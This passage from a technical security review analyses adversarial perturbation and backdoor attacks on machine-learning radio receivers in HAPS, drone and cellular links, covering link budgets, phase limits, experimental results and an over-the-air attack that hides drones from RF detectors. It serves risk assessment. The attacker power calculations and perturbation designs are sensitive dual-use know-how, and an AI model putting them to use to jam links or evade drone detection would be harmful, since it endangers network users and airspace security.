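The test represented the receiver's own error in finding the centre frequency, which shifts the signal and the perturbation together. An attacker transmitting separately also introduces a mismatch between two oscillators. At 2 GHz, an oscillator error of one part in a million is 2 kHz, which rotates the perturbation's phase by 92 degrees within one block at a million samples per second. Phones correct such errors by locking onto the base station's signal, and an attacker could do the same.

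Doppler shift is smaller. A platform approaching at 10 m/s shifts a 2 GHz signal by 67 Hz, which turns the phase by only 3 degrees in a block. But the phase turns by 60 degrees in 2.5 ms, so the attacker's knowledge of it quickly goes out of date unless the attacker also tracks the motion.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, studied how much a late start weakens an attack. They attacked a classifier that tells LoRa radios (low-power transmitters for sensors and similar devices) apart by small flaws in their hardware. They recorded real radios but added the perturbation to the recordings digitally. The attacker used the first two of eight repeated preamble symbols to synchronise, then waited up to 1 ms more before sending a universal perturbation.

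The perturbation that started late did less damage than one covering the whole packet, but more than one sent continuously without alignment. With more power, its effect came close to the ideal case. In one test, the attacker also had to design the perturbation using other devices and another type of network. At a PSR of −18 dB at the model's input, the receiver still misidentified 81.7 percent of packets, 81.3 points more than with noise of equal power. A 1 ms delay would be more serious on a faster link, since at a million samples per second it lasts nearly eight blocks of 128 samples.

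An attacker who must receive a signal before sending a perturbation is also delayed by the longer signal path. If a user is 50 km from a HAPS at 20 km altitude and the attacker is on the ground directly below the platform, the route from user to attacker to platform is 15.8 km longer than the direct one. The perturbation then arrives 53 microseconds late even if the attacker computes it instantly. At the same sample rate, 53 of the 128 samples have already reached the platform. An attacker standing next to the user avoids nearly all of this delay, as does one who sends a universal perturbation that tolerates shifts in time, like Sadeghi and Larsson's.

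Attackers can allow for some of these errors in advance. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) describes a radar attack method that includes time shifts, phase rotations and noise in the design of the perturbation. Such a method works best for small errors. In the linear example, averaging the waveform over every possible phase would cancel it out.

### Designing with and without the channel

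Early attacks on modulation recognisers, including Sadeghi and Larsson's, added the perturbation directly to the receiver's input. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020), Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues simulated a perturbation transmitted to the receiver over a wireless channel. They attacked the same kind of eleven-class network with blocks of 128 complex samples, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. The attacker's path was ten times the reference distance, with Rayleigh fading, random shadowing and a path-loss exponent of 2.7, which represents an urban area. Each sample $i$ had its own channel factor $g_i$.

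A perturbation designed as if every $g_i$ were 1 did little at low power, and accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. The path had changed both the size and the phase of the samples. Kim and colleagues then gave the attacker exact knowledge of $g_i$ and compared three designs. If $d_i$ is the perturbation that would work best when added directly at the receiver, the attacker sends one of the following, scaled to the power limit:

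| Design | Transmitted sample | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Channel inversion | $d_i/g_i$ | Make the received perturbation an exact scaled copy of $d_i$ |
| Minimum mean-square error | $\gamma\,g_i^{*}d_i/(\lvert g_i\rvert^2+\lambda)$ | Come close to that copy without spending too much on weak samples |
| Maximum received perturbation power | $g_i^{*}d_i$ | Correct the phase and put power where the path is strong |

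The constant $\gamma$ sets the size of the copy, and $\lambda$ enforces the power limit. All three correct the phase, but channel inversion did much worse than maximum received power because it puts more power into the samples that the path weakens. Suppose the path passes one sample at full amplitude and another at a tenth, and both affect the classifier's score equally. Inversion puts 99 percent of the power into the weak sample, while maximum received power puts 99 percent into the strong one and shifts the score five times as far.

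The strongest attack at most power levels was a version of the maximum-power design that accepted any wrong class. The paper plots accuracies without stating the percentages, and it measures attack strength relative to noise. At the paper's signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, a perturbation as strong as the noise has a PSR of −10 dB, if both ratios are measured at the same point.

The ranking of the three designs probably matters little for a HAPS. On a narrowband link, the channel hardly changes during a block of 128 microseconds, so all the $g_i$ are nearly equal and the three designs become the same phase-corrected waveform. An attacker who ignores the channel also makes the same phase error throughout the block instead of a different one for each sample. By the calculation above, that attacker could succeed up to half the time, given enough power. The near-total failure in the simulation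 may therefore overstate how much the channel protects a HAPS.

Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who knew less. An attacker who knew only the channel's statistics generated random examples of the channel, designed a perturbation for each, and extracted the main direction the perturbations shared. This worked less well than a universal perturbation built from 40 recorded inputs with exact knowledge of the channel. At high power, the universal perturbation also beat channel inversion, which used both the exact signal and the exact channel. In these simulations, knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the current signal.

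The group's longer paper, *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), added a second receiver. A perturbation designed for one receiver's channel had no effect on the other, though a joint design could fool both. An attacker targeting several drones would therefore have to know the channel to each. A surrogate model with the victim's architecture but different training data was about as useful as the victim's own model when the attacker knew only the channel's statistics. At high power, a surrogate with an extra hidden layer did only about as well as an attack that ignored the channel. These results all assumed perfect synchronisation and one antenna per device.

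Later work has tested more kinds of channel error. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* attacks systems whose designers train the transmitter and receiver together as one neural network. At a PSR of −6 dB, a perturbation designed on one receiver raised the block error rate of others from about 2.5 percent to between 7.4 and 8.7 percent. In further simulations with the PSR set at the transmitter, universal perturbations still did damage under Rayleigh fading, Rician fading (which includes a direct wave), frequency and timing offsets, and channel estimation errors. They did less damage as path loss grew. Rician fading is the closest of these conditions to a HAPS link, but the study included no hardware test.

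Many simulations still leave out the signal path from the attacker to the receiver. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, attacked learned 5G receivers by adding the perturbation at the antennas, with perfect synchronisation. They describe the result as "a vulnerability of the receiver model rather than a realizable over-the-air attack". Their attacker could choose 3,584 complex numbers, one for each combination of 14 symbols, 128 subcarriers and two receiving antennas. A real attacker with one antenna could choose only 1,792, because it sends a single waveform that reaches both receiving antennas in slightly different versions. It could not set the perturbation at each antenna separately.

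### Two link budgets at 2 GHz

A link budget shows how much power the attacker needs, assuming that phase and timing are right. In free space, the path loss in decibels is

$$L_{\mathrm{dB}}=92.4+20\log_{10} f_{\mathrm{GHz}}+20\log_{10} d_{\mathrm{km}} .$$

Researchers commonly use this formula for HAPS links. *Interference-Aware Downlink Power Control for High-Altitude Platform Stations* (2026), for example, combines free-space loss over the slant distance with Rician fading.

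Both link budgets below ignore fading, rain, obstacles and hardware losses, and assume that the signal and the perturbation have the same band, polarisation and duration. Transmit powers are those radiated towards the receiver, so the platform's 50 dBm already includes its antenna gain. Received levels exclude the receiver's antenna gain, which is the same for both signals unless stated otherwise.

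| | Uplink to the HAPS | Downlink to a user |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate transmitter | Phone, 23 dBm, 50 km away | HAPS, 50 dBm, 20 km away |
| Path loss of the signal | 132.4 dB | 124.5 dB |
| Signal at the receiver | −109.4 dBm | −74.5 dBm |
| Target PSR at the receiver | −10 dB | −4 dB |
| Perturbation needed at the receiver | −119.4 dBm | −78.5 dBm |
| Attacker's distance and path loss | 20 km, 124.5 dB | 1 km, 98.5 dB |
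| Attacker's transmit power | About 5 dBm (3 mW) | About 20 dBm (100 mW) |
| The same, with the attacker in a sidelobe 20 dB down | About 25 dBm (316 mW) | Not considered |

The uplink target is the level at which Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation halved a recogniser's accuracy. The downlink target allows the attacker 6 dB more, which would offset a phase error of 60 degrees in the linear example.

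The required power is modest because the legitimate signal has also travelled a long way. Subtracting one path from the other leaves

$$P_{\mathrm a}=P_{\mathrm s}+\mathrm{PSR}+20\log_{10}\frac{d_{\mathrm a}}{d_{\mathrm s}}+G_{\mathrm s}-G_{\mathrm a},$$

where $d_{\mathrm a}$ and $d_{\mathrm s}$ are the attacker's and the legitimate transmitter's distances from the receiver, and $G_{\mathrm a}$ and $G_{\mathrm s}$ are the receiver's gains towards them. The frequency cancels, and only the ratio of the distances matters. Great height is therefore no protection in itself. Ahmad and Alouini calculate that a HAPS at 20 km has 28 dB less path loss than a satellite at 500 km, but that benefits users and attackers alike.

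In the uplink, the receiving antenna matters more than the distance. Nokia's white paper *HAPS* proposes an array with six panels facing outwards and one facing straight down. With that layout, a side panel would serve a user 50 km away, and an attacker directly below the platform would be outside that panel's main beam. The 20 dB of suppression in the table is an assumption, and it raises the power the attacker needs to slightly more than a phone's maximum of 200 mW. An attacker standing next to the user would have the same distance and antenna gain as the user, and would need only 13 dBm (20 mW), which is 12 dB less than from directly below the platform.

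The uplink budget also applies to a transparent payload, which amplifies signal and perturbation alike.

The downlink figure depends on the attacker's surroundings. Free-space loss over 1 km is plausible from a hilltop, a tall building or another drone. At street level, the path-loss exponent of 2.7 that Kim and colleagues used for urban areas would add 21 dB if applied beyond the first metre, so the attacker would need about 41 dBm, or 13 W. At 100 m with a clear path, 1 mW would be enough. An attack on a HAPS downlink is therefore local, because the attacker needs more power with each extra kilometre while the platform's signal stays the same.

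### Line of sight, beams and motion

When the path to the platform is clear, an attacker who knows the platform's altitude and position can calculate the path loss and predict the perturbation's strength without feedback from the receiver. The direct wave also limits the effect of scattering. If it carries ten times the power of the scattered copies, scattering typically rotates the phase by about 13 degrees, which weakens the attack very little. In Rayleigh fading, where there is no direct wave, the attacker cannot predict the phase from geometry.

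The clarity of the path depends mainly on the elevation angle, which is how high the platform appears above the horizon from the ground. 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, calls this angle the critical parameter for fading on HAPS and satellite links. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty-Aware Beamforming for HAPS Massive MIMO under Imperfect CSI* (2026) models the strength of the direct wave as a function of this angle, and *Hemispherical Antenna Array Architecture for High-Altitude Platform Stations* (2024) does the same for the probability that a direct path exists. *A Vision and Framework for the High Altitude Platform Station (HAPS) Networks* (2020) notes that most of the objects that scatter the signal are near the ground. An attacker can therefore reduce scattering by choosing an open site, which ordinary users usually can't do.

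Line of sight also enlarges the area from which an attack is possible. According to ITU (2018), a platform at an altitude of 20 km can cover a radius of 50 km if users see it more than 20 degrees above the horizon, and up to 200 km in some circumstances if 5 degrees is enough. The larger circle has 16 times the area, about 126,000 km². From its edge, an attacker aiming for the same uplink PSR would need 25 dBm with equal antenna gain, or 45 dBm (32 W) in a sidelobe 20 dB down. A patrol could search the area around a ground mast for a suspicious transmitter, but a circle this large would be much harder to search.

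Narrow beams help the defender, but not all the time. *Coverage Analysis of Large-Scale HAPS Networks Using Directional Beams* (2026) models a platform that turns its beam from one user to the next. The gain is highest when the platform's and user's beams point at each other, and lower towards everyone else. A stationary attacker's signal would therefore be strong while the platform serves someone nearby and weak when it turns elsewhere. An attacker who can't predict the schedule may fall short of the PSR needed, or may use more power to compensate and become easier to notice. A receiver with several antennas can also steer a null towards the attacker, as discussed later.

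The same paper treats the platform's drift as negligible, which is reasonable for coverage but would be a mistake for phase. If a platform at 20 km moves from directly overhead to a point 5 km to one side, the path loss rises by less than 0.3 dB, but the path becomes 616 m longer, or about 4,100 wavelengths at 2 GHz. To predict the phase within 60 degrees from position alone, the attacker would have to know the path length to 2.5 cm. It is more practical to measure the path from the platform's own transmissions and correct for it, which an attacker can do if the network uses the same frequency in both directions and the measurement is only a few milliseconds old.

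That correction covers only the attacker's path. In the uplink, the perturbation's effect depends on its phase relative to the user's signal, and a receiver that corrects its input for the user's channel also rotates the perturbation. The attacker therefore also needs to know something about the user's path to the platform, which is hard to measure from another location.

### A HAPS, a low drone and a ground cell

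The table compares three receivers when the attacker is on flat ground. The assumed speed towards or away from the attacker is 10 m/s for the HAPS and 20 m/s for the drone.

| | HAPS at 20 km | Drone at 100 m | Ground mast of 30 m | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius within which the antenna is at least 20 degrees above the horizon | 50 km | 275 m | 82 m | ITU for the HAPS, geometry for the others |
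| Area within that radius | 7,850 km² | 0.24 km² | 0.02 km² | Calculated |
| Attacker's path | Usually clear, with weak scattering | Clear at close range or over open country | Often blocked, with strong scattering | Channel models and general radio experience |
| Time for motion to turn the phase by 60 degrees at 2 GHz | 2.5 ms | 1.25 ms | No motion at the mast, but traffic and the attacker's movement change the path | Calculated from assumed speeds |

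A low drone is in some ways the easiest of the three to attack. It often has a clear path to the ground and little room for an antenna that could reject the attacker's signal. At 2 GHz, an eight-by-eight array with the usual half-wavelength spacing is about 60 cm wide, too large for many small drones. The attacker's main difficulty is the drone's motion, because the phase changes quickly and a turn can alter the drone's antenna gain. A HAPS can carry a larger array and moves more predictably, but it is visible to attackers across a whole region. At a ground cell, buildings block many attackers and scatter the signals of others, so the attacker usually has to measure the channel or rely on its statistics.

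Measurements support parts of this comparison, but none covers an attack on a HAPS. *Special Articles on 5G Evolution & 6G (2)*, published by NTT DOCOMO, describes the first measurement of 38 GHz propagation from the lower stratosphere, which used a high-altitude aircraft at various elevation angles and in various weather, and examined how the aircraft's turns affected the signal. That work concerns a legitimate link at a much higher frequency than 2 GHz. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, by Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), provides more direct evidence for low drones, from tests that transmitted perturbations over the air with four types of drone. Both link budgets and all the phase and timing figures for aerial links are calculations.

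An assessor who wants better figures than the free-space ones can start from the propagation methods in ITU (2025), which treats the design of HAPS links separately from interference between systems. The interference methods suit the attacker's path better because the assessor needs to know how good that path can be, whereas a network designer needs to know how bad the path to a user can get.

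## Attacks on modulation recognition and radio-based drone detection

Researchers have studied attacks on modulation recognisers since 2018, and these are the best-documented attacks relevant to aerial networks. Most experiments add the perturbation to stored samples. The main exception is an over-the-air attack on systems that detect drones by their radio signals.

### From raw samples to a label

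A transmitter encodes bits by choosing points from a fixed set called a constellation, each representing one amplitude and phase of the wave. Four-phase modulation (QPSK) has four points and 64-QAM has 64. In *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe modulation recognition as choosing the scheme that most probably produced a received block when the fading, timing, frequency offset and phase are unknown. Older methods calculate that probability directly or compare hand-designed statistics of the signal, while a neural network learns the rule from labelled examples.

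The network that Sadeghi and Larsson attacked takes the real and imaginary parts of 128 samples. Its convolutional layers slide short filters along the block and respond to local patterns, such as a jump in phase. Later layers combine the responses into one score $Z_k$ for each of eleven schemes, and the highest score wins. A decision boundary lies wherever two schemes tie for the highest score. For a block $x$ of class $y$, the distance to the boundary with class $k$ is roughly

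$$d_k\approx\frac{Z_y(x)-Z_k(x)}{\|\nabla_x Z_y(x)-\nabla_x Z_k(x)\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the lead that the attacker must overcome, and the denominator is how fast that lead shrinks when the input moves in the attacker's best direction. The wrong class with the smallest $d_k$ requires the smallest change to the input.

A perturbation can push a signal across the classifier's decision boundary without damaging the message. Suppose there is one sample per symbol and the perturbation is spread evenly at a PSR of −20 dB, so that each symbol moves by 0.1 of the signal's typical amplitude. On the same scale, a QPSK symbol is 0.71 from the point where a demodulator would decode it as its neighbour, and a 64-QAM symbol is 0.15 away, so without noise the demodulator still gets both right. With 256-QAM the distance is only 0.08, and the same perturbation could cause bit errors. The classifier can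 be more sensitive than the demodulator because it combines evidence from the whole block, where many small shifts can add up, while the demodulator decides one symbol at a time.

### The attacks of 2018 and 2019

Sadeghi and Larsson's attack on individual inputs assumed that the attacker knew the model and the exact input. For each wrong class, the attack calculated one gradient to get a direction, then used bisection to find the shortest step in that direction that changed the label. It then chose the class that needed the smallest perturbation. When the perturbation was about as strong as the noise, the network misclassified every signal at all three plotted signal-to-noise ratios.

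They computed their universal perturbation by stacking the gradients of a small set of inputs in a matrix and taking its first principal component, the direction the gradients had most in common. With 50 inputs this took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the original method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and it fooled the network more often. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) still uses the method as a test, alongside FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

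Usama, Asim and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, tested whether other kinds of classifier would resist attack better than a neural network. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on a neural network with four hidden layers, using eight digital schemes from the dataset that Sadeghi and Larsson had used. They then gave the altered samples to eight other classifiers, including a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a random forest. Accuracy fell for all nine, so replacing the neural network with an older method does not by itself protect against the attack. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the paper reports neither the power of the perturbation nor how much noise of equal power would reduce accuracy.

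### Filters and other obstacles in recent attacks

A receiver normally filters its input to the signal's band before classifying it, but many published attacks omit this step. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, measured the filter's effect on attacks against a classifier of 26 schemes, at a PSR of −20 dB and a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 dB. Without a filter, four existing attacks changed the label of 92 to 98 percent of the signals that the classifier had recognised correctly. With a filter that passed 135 kHz of the 200 kHz sampled band, they changed 41 to 45 percent.

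The filter removed about 30 percent of the perturbation's power relative to the signal, which seems too little to halve the success rate. The classifier was probably most sensitive to frequencies outside the signal's band, where ordinary attacks put part of their energy. Wen and colleagues then passed each gradient through the filter before using it, which kept the perturbation inside the band. This version changed 93 percent of labels without the filter, 90 percent with it, and more than 87 percent with three other filter types. An assessor should discount attack results obtained without a receive filter, but shouldn't count the filter as protection. For a cellular link, the attacker can look up the signal's bandwidth. The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the model, and Wen and colleagues did not study how the radio path affects the perturbation, leaving that to future work.

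Other recent studies assume the attacker can alter the data after it is received. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, consider Open RAN, a design in which base-station components from different vendors exchange data over open interfaces. They perturb clean, equalised samples in storage or in transit between components, and acknowledge that an over-the-air attack would first have to compensate for multipath. A HAPS that split its base station between the aircraft and the ground could send similar data over the feeder link. An attacker would need access to that link or to the equipment at either end.

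In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against seven attacks, using stored signals of 1,024 samples each. One black-box attack estimates the gradient by making small changes to a signal and observing the classifier's output, with 50 rounds of 30 trials per signal. An outsider cannot query a radio receiver's classifier this way.

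Ma and colleagues attacked radio fingerprinting, the task of telling transmitters apart. Research on this task has the same gap. *Replicating the Signature* (2026) notes that most earlier studies fed the attack samples straight into the classifier. It tests its impersonation attack both that way and over the air, with an attacker who can record the target device but has no access to the victim's receiver or model.

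### Backdoors planted in training data

A backdoor is an error that an attacker plants in a model during training and activates later. The attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training signals and labels them all as one target modulation scheme. The trained model then classifies signals with the trigger as the target scheme. It handles ordinary signals normally, so a normal accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor.

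Earlier backdoor attacks on radio altered the dataset after reception. Salmi and Bogucka (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, create the trigger in the transmitter's power amplifier, which clips any sample above an amplitude limit. The attacker finds samples within 10 percent of that limit and raises them above it, producing extra distortion that resembles a normal hardware flaw. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker trains a second network to imitate the amplifier, uses it to estimate the distortion, and transmits that estimate alongside a legitimate signal.

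In simulation at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB, poisoning 5 percent of the training symbols caused the model to classify about 95 percent of triggered signals as the target modulation scheme. Two earlier digital backdoors needed 12 and 15 percent poisoning for the same result. Accuracy on clean signals stayed within about 2 percent of the unpoisoned model's. Three standard detection methods failed to find the backdoor. One flags a scheme if its anomaly index exceeds 2, and every scheme scored between 0.92 and 1.13.

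The attacker also has to change the labels, so the attack is less purely physical than its name implies. A dishonest user could do this if the operator automatically labelled recordings with the modulation that the network had scheduled. The user would send a different modulation with the trigger added, although the base station would fail to decode the transmission and might discard the recording. The simulation also adds the trigger directly to the test signal, and Salmi and Bogucka rely on an earlier study of a different trigger as evidence that theirs would survive a fading channel.

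A companion paper, *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026), describes an attack that places the trigger in the part of the signal that most influences the target scheme's score. To find that part, the attack replaces short windows of the signal one at a time and measures how much each contributes to the score. With about 4 percent poisoning, it succeeded 69 percent of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of −16 dB and 80 percent at 16 dB. Two older attacks succeeded 23 and 41 percent of the time at −16 dB, but one of them matched it at 16 dB. The new attack worked on three types of neural network.

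The paper says the attacker has the training data but no access to the model, yet the calculation uses the model's scores, so a real attacker would need a surrogate model. For two of the three detection methods, the paper also gives the same figures as the amplifier study, even though the trigger and signals are different, so it is safer not to treat these results as independent evidence that those methods fail.

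As with other poisoning attacks, the risk to an aerial network is greatest if the operator retrains on signals recorded in flight. Once the backdoor is in place, the attacker needs only a reusable trigger. Neither paper includes a hardware test.

### Hiding one drone from five detectors

Airports and power plants can detect drones by picking up their control and video signals. In the systems that Gazit and colleagues attacked, the receiver turns the radio band into a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other. An object detector like those used on photographs then draws a box around each drone's transmissions and identifies the drone's model. The attacker wants the detector to miss one drone but still detect the others, so that the system seems to work.

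The recordings cover 100 MHz of spectrum around 2.45 GHz, sampled at 122.88 million samples per second. Each image covers 1,024 time steps and 1,024 frequencies, or about 8.5 ms. The perturbation is a waveform of 65,536 samples that lasts 0.53 ms and repeats continuously, about 16 times per image. It is universal and made for one drone model. It is designed as a waveform rather than as changes to pixels because an attacker can't easily turn altered pixels back into a signal that a radio can send.

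The design minimises two terms. The first falls with the detector's confidence in the target drone, and the second, which has twice the weight, penalises any change in the scores for the other drones. The waveform was shifted by a random amount at each training step so that it would work without being synchronised with the drone. The drone's average signal also had to be at least 10 dB stronger than the perturbation at the detector's input, a PSR of at most −10 dB.

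The tests used four drones (the Mavic 2 Zoom, Mavic Pro, Mavic Air and Matrice 600) and five object detectors (Faster R-CNN and four versions of the widely used YOLO family). In the digital tests, the waveform was added to recordings. The table gives the range of average precision across the five detectors when the Mavic 2 Zoom was the target, where 1 is perfect detection.

| Attacker's knowledge | Target drone | Other drones |
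|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90–0.98 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Random noise of equal power | 0.90–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Full access to the detector | 0–0.08 | 0.81–0.96 |
| A surrogate of the same architecture, trained on other data | 0.35–0.62 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Surrogates of all five architectures | 0.23–0.54 | 0.92–0.97 |
| Surrogates of the other four architectures only | 0.33–0.64 | 0.94–0.98 |

An equal amount of noise had almost no effect, so the waveform's shape caused the damage. Results varied more for the other targets. With surrogates of all five architectures, the score for the Mavic Air fell to 0.04 on one detector but stayed at 0.80 on another, and the score for the Mavic Pro stayed at 0.90 or higher on two of the five detectors.

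Gazit and colleagues then transmitted the waveform from a separate radio, with its power matched to the digital tests. They report over-the-air results only for the Mavic 2 Zoom and the waveform designed on surrogates of all five architectures. The other three drones transmitted at the same time on separate channels. The table gives the percentage of signals that each detector missed, without and then with the attack. The last column gives the distance at which the detector missed the most signals from the other drones under attack.

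| Detector | Target at 3 m | Target at 5 m | Target at 7 m | Other drones, worst distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 1.7 → 100 | 0.9 → 100 | 3.0 → 100 | 3.6 → 6.8 |
| YOLOv8 | 1.0 → 100 | 0.2 → 100 | 1.3 → 99.5 | 11.0 → 13.6 |
| YOLOv9 | 0.7 → 71.5 | 5.2 → 100 | 9.6 → 100 | 1.7 → 12.3 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.4 → 100 | 1.7 → 100 | 3.0 → 100 | 12.3 → 18.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.9 → 90.3 | 2.9 → 90.7 | 7.6 → 87.5 | 14.7 → 6.9 |

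The attack looks stronger over the air than in the digital tests, but the two were measured differently. The over-the-air test counted a signal as missed once the detector's confidence fell below 0.4. The digital tests used average precision, which takes all confidence levels into account and so gives some credit for weak detections. The digital tests also included a control with noise of equal power, which makes it unlikely that plain interference explains the result, but the over-the-air test had no such control.

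The conditions also favoured the attacker. The drones were switched on but idle, in an office, at fixed distances of no more than 7 m, and the target stayed on a channel chosen in advance. A drone in flight sends different traffic and may change channel, and its signal fades as it moves. The attacker's surrogate models had the same five architectures as the models under test, so the over-the-air figures are close to a best case for the attacker. The digital results suggest that guessing the architecture wrong would weaken the attack but not stop it.

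Some of the obstacles described earlier matter much less here. Each frequency step in the spectrogram is 120 kHz wide, while a drone flying at 20 m/s shifts its signal by about 160 Hz, so Doppler would hardly change the image. The detector also discards the phase of the spectrogram, so the relative phase of the two signals matters only where the perturbation overlaps the drone's signal. If the drone carried the second transmitter, both signals would follow almost the same path and the PSR would stay the same at any distance. A drone transmitting 100 mW would then need only 10 mW for the perturbation. Nobody has tested this attack in flight, but the power requirement would not prevent it.

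### When a link depends on recognising the modulation

Hjaiji and colleagues write in their HAPS threat taxonomy that fooling a modulation recogniser leads to "communication failures between high-altitude platforms and ground stations". They cite Sadeghi and Larsson, who measured a classifier's accuracy but did not simulate a link. Liu and colleagues also write that such attacks can disrupt communication links. Whether an attack does so depends on how the receiver obtains the modulation type.

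In a standard cellular link, the network specifies the modulation. For LTE uplink transmissions, 3GPP's *8.6 Modulation order, redundancy version and transport block size determination* requires the phone to read a "modulation and coding scheme" field in the network's control message. The base station chose the scheme, so it can demodulate the phone's signal without a modulation recogniser. 5G works the same way, and the network also configures or signals which table of schemes to use, as 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0* sets out. SoftBank and Sceye's airship carried a 4G base station, so fooling a modulation recogniser would not have cut off its phone calls.

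An attacker could instead target the control message. 3GPP's *NR; Multiplexing and channel coding* (2025) specifies a separate physical channel, an error-correcting code and a checksum for these messages. Ordinary jamming, if strong enough, would make the checksum fail, and the phone would miss the transmission.

The perturbation can also harm the data by interfering with the signal. At a PSR of −10 dB, an evenly spread perturbation moves each symbol by 0.32 of the signal's amplitude, about twice the margin of 64-QAM. The network would probably respond by switching to a slower, more robust scheme. An assessor could easily blame the classifier for the lower data rate, so the test should include a run with the classifier switched off.

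Misclassification does direct damage in three other uses. The first is a blind receiver, which gets no message identifying the modulation. *Data-Driven Modulation and Antenna Classification of Wireless Digital Communication Signals* (2020) describes such a receiver as configuring itself through modulation recognition. If it mistakes 16-QAM for QPSK, it recovers at most two of the four bits in each symbol, and the packet is lost. The taxonomy's claim is correct in this case. If the packet has a checksum, the receiver can still limit the damage by storing the samples and trying the next scheme on its list.

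A spectrum-monitoring station is not part of the link it observes, so a wrong label does not break the connection. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) lists surveillance of illegal signals among the civil uses of recognition, and Huang and colleagues add the search for sources of interference, including on aviation's ground-to-air channels. An attacker could make an unlicensed transmitter look like a permitted one, or create false alarms that waste inspectors' time. Similarly, in Gazit and colleagues' attack, the drone keeps its control link while the airport gets no warning. A HAPS could monitor a large region, so fooling one classifier could leave a large gap in monitoring. An operator who keeps the recordings can at least check them later with another method.

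*FSOS-AMC* (2024) lists cognitive radio, in which a radio senses the spectrum and transmits on free channels, among the applications of modulation recognition. If the classifier mistakes an attacker's signal for a licensed user's, the radio stays silent and loses the use of the channel. If it fails to recognise a licensed user, the radio may transmit on the same channel and interfere with that user's link. *Learning Self-Awareness Models for Physical Layer Security in Cognitive and AI-enabled Radios* (2022) describes a drone that identifies a jammer's modulation. The drone makes one prediction for each modulation scheme it has learned and picks the scheme whose prediction best fits the received signal. A jammer that imitated another scheme could lead the drone to choose the wrong countermeasure.

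The distinction could become less clear if operators adopt large shared models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) warns that a perturbation may affect more tasks when they share one model than when each has its own. A signal designed to change a modulation label might also disturb a function that the link needs. Current cellular standards give no reason to assume this applies to a HAPS today.

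### Protecting a transmitter from an eavesdropper

A transmitter can use the same technique to hide its own signal, which Flowers and colleagues describe as "self protect". An eavesdropper who doesn't know the modulation has to recognise it before decoding the signal, and the transmitter can make that recognition fail. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019) was an early paper to set out the aim of altering the signal so that an intruder's classifier fails more often, while the intended receiver keeps its usual decoder and makes few extra bit errors.

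A transmitter that sends the signal and the perturbation together avoids the phase and timing problems that an outside attacker faces on a HAPS link. However, the perturbation uses transmit power, and a small drone has little of it. *Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification* (2020) passes the signal through a specially designed filter instead of adding a separate perturbation. In *How to Make 5G Communications "Invisible"* (2020), a cooperating transmitter that knows the signal in advance sends the perturbation. It tries to make the eavesdropper's classifier label the signal as noise while keeping bit errors at the intended receiver below a limit.

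Wen and colleagues designed their band-limited attack to hide a signal's modulation from an eavesdropper, and it still worked after filtering, which is encouraging for the defender. However, they did not report bit errors at the intended receiver, so the effect on the legitimate link is unknown. They also assumed that the transmitter knows the eavesdropper's classifier. A real eavesdropper could record the signal and try several classifiers later, and the perturbation would have to fool all of them. Even then, it would hide only the modulation, so the message would still need encryption.

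## Attacks on channel estimation and channel feedback

A cellular link needs a channel estimate to work, but it does not need a modulation recogniser. An attacker can therefore slow the link by corrupting the estimate, whereas a wrong modulation label would not affect it.

### From pilot to beam

Many mobile networks use frequency-division duplexing (FDD), which puts the uplink and downlink in separate frequency bands. The radio path behaves differently in each band, so the base station can't learn the downlink channel from the phone's uplink signal alone. The phone has to measure the downlink and report it. With many antennas, the full report is too large to send often, so researchers have proposed compressing it with two neural networks, one on the phone and one at the base station, a design 3GPP has studied.

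Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated the whole chain for a base station with 32 antennas and a phone with one:

1. The base station sends pilots on 1,024 subcarriers, which are narrow frequency channels side by side. Each antenna has 32 subcarriers to itself, so the phone can tell the antennas apart.
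2. The phone estimates the channel with a linear formula that weighs the received pilots against the channel's known statistics. The result is 864 complex numbers, one for each of 27 delays and 32 antennas.
3. A neural network in the phone, the encoder, compresses these to 104 real numbers.
4. The phone rounds each number to one of four levels, which takes two bits. The whole report is 208 bits.
5. The phone sends the bits with a checksum, and repeats them if the check fails.
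6. A second neural network, the decoder, reconstructs the channel at the base station.
7. The base station weights each antenna's signal so that, if the reconstruction is right, all 32 copies reach the phone in phase.

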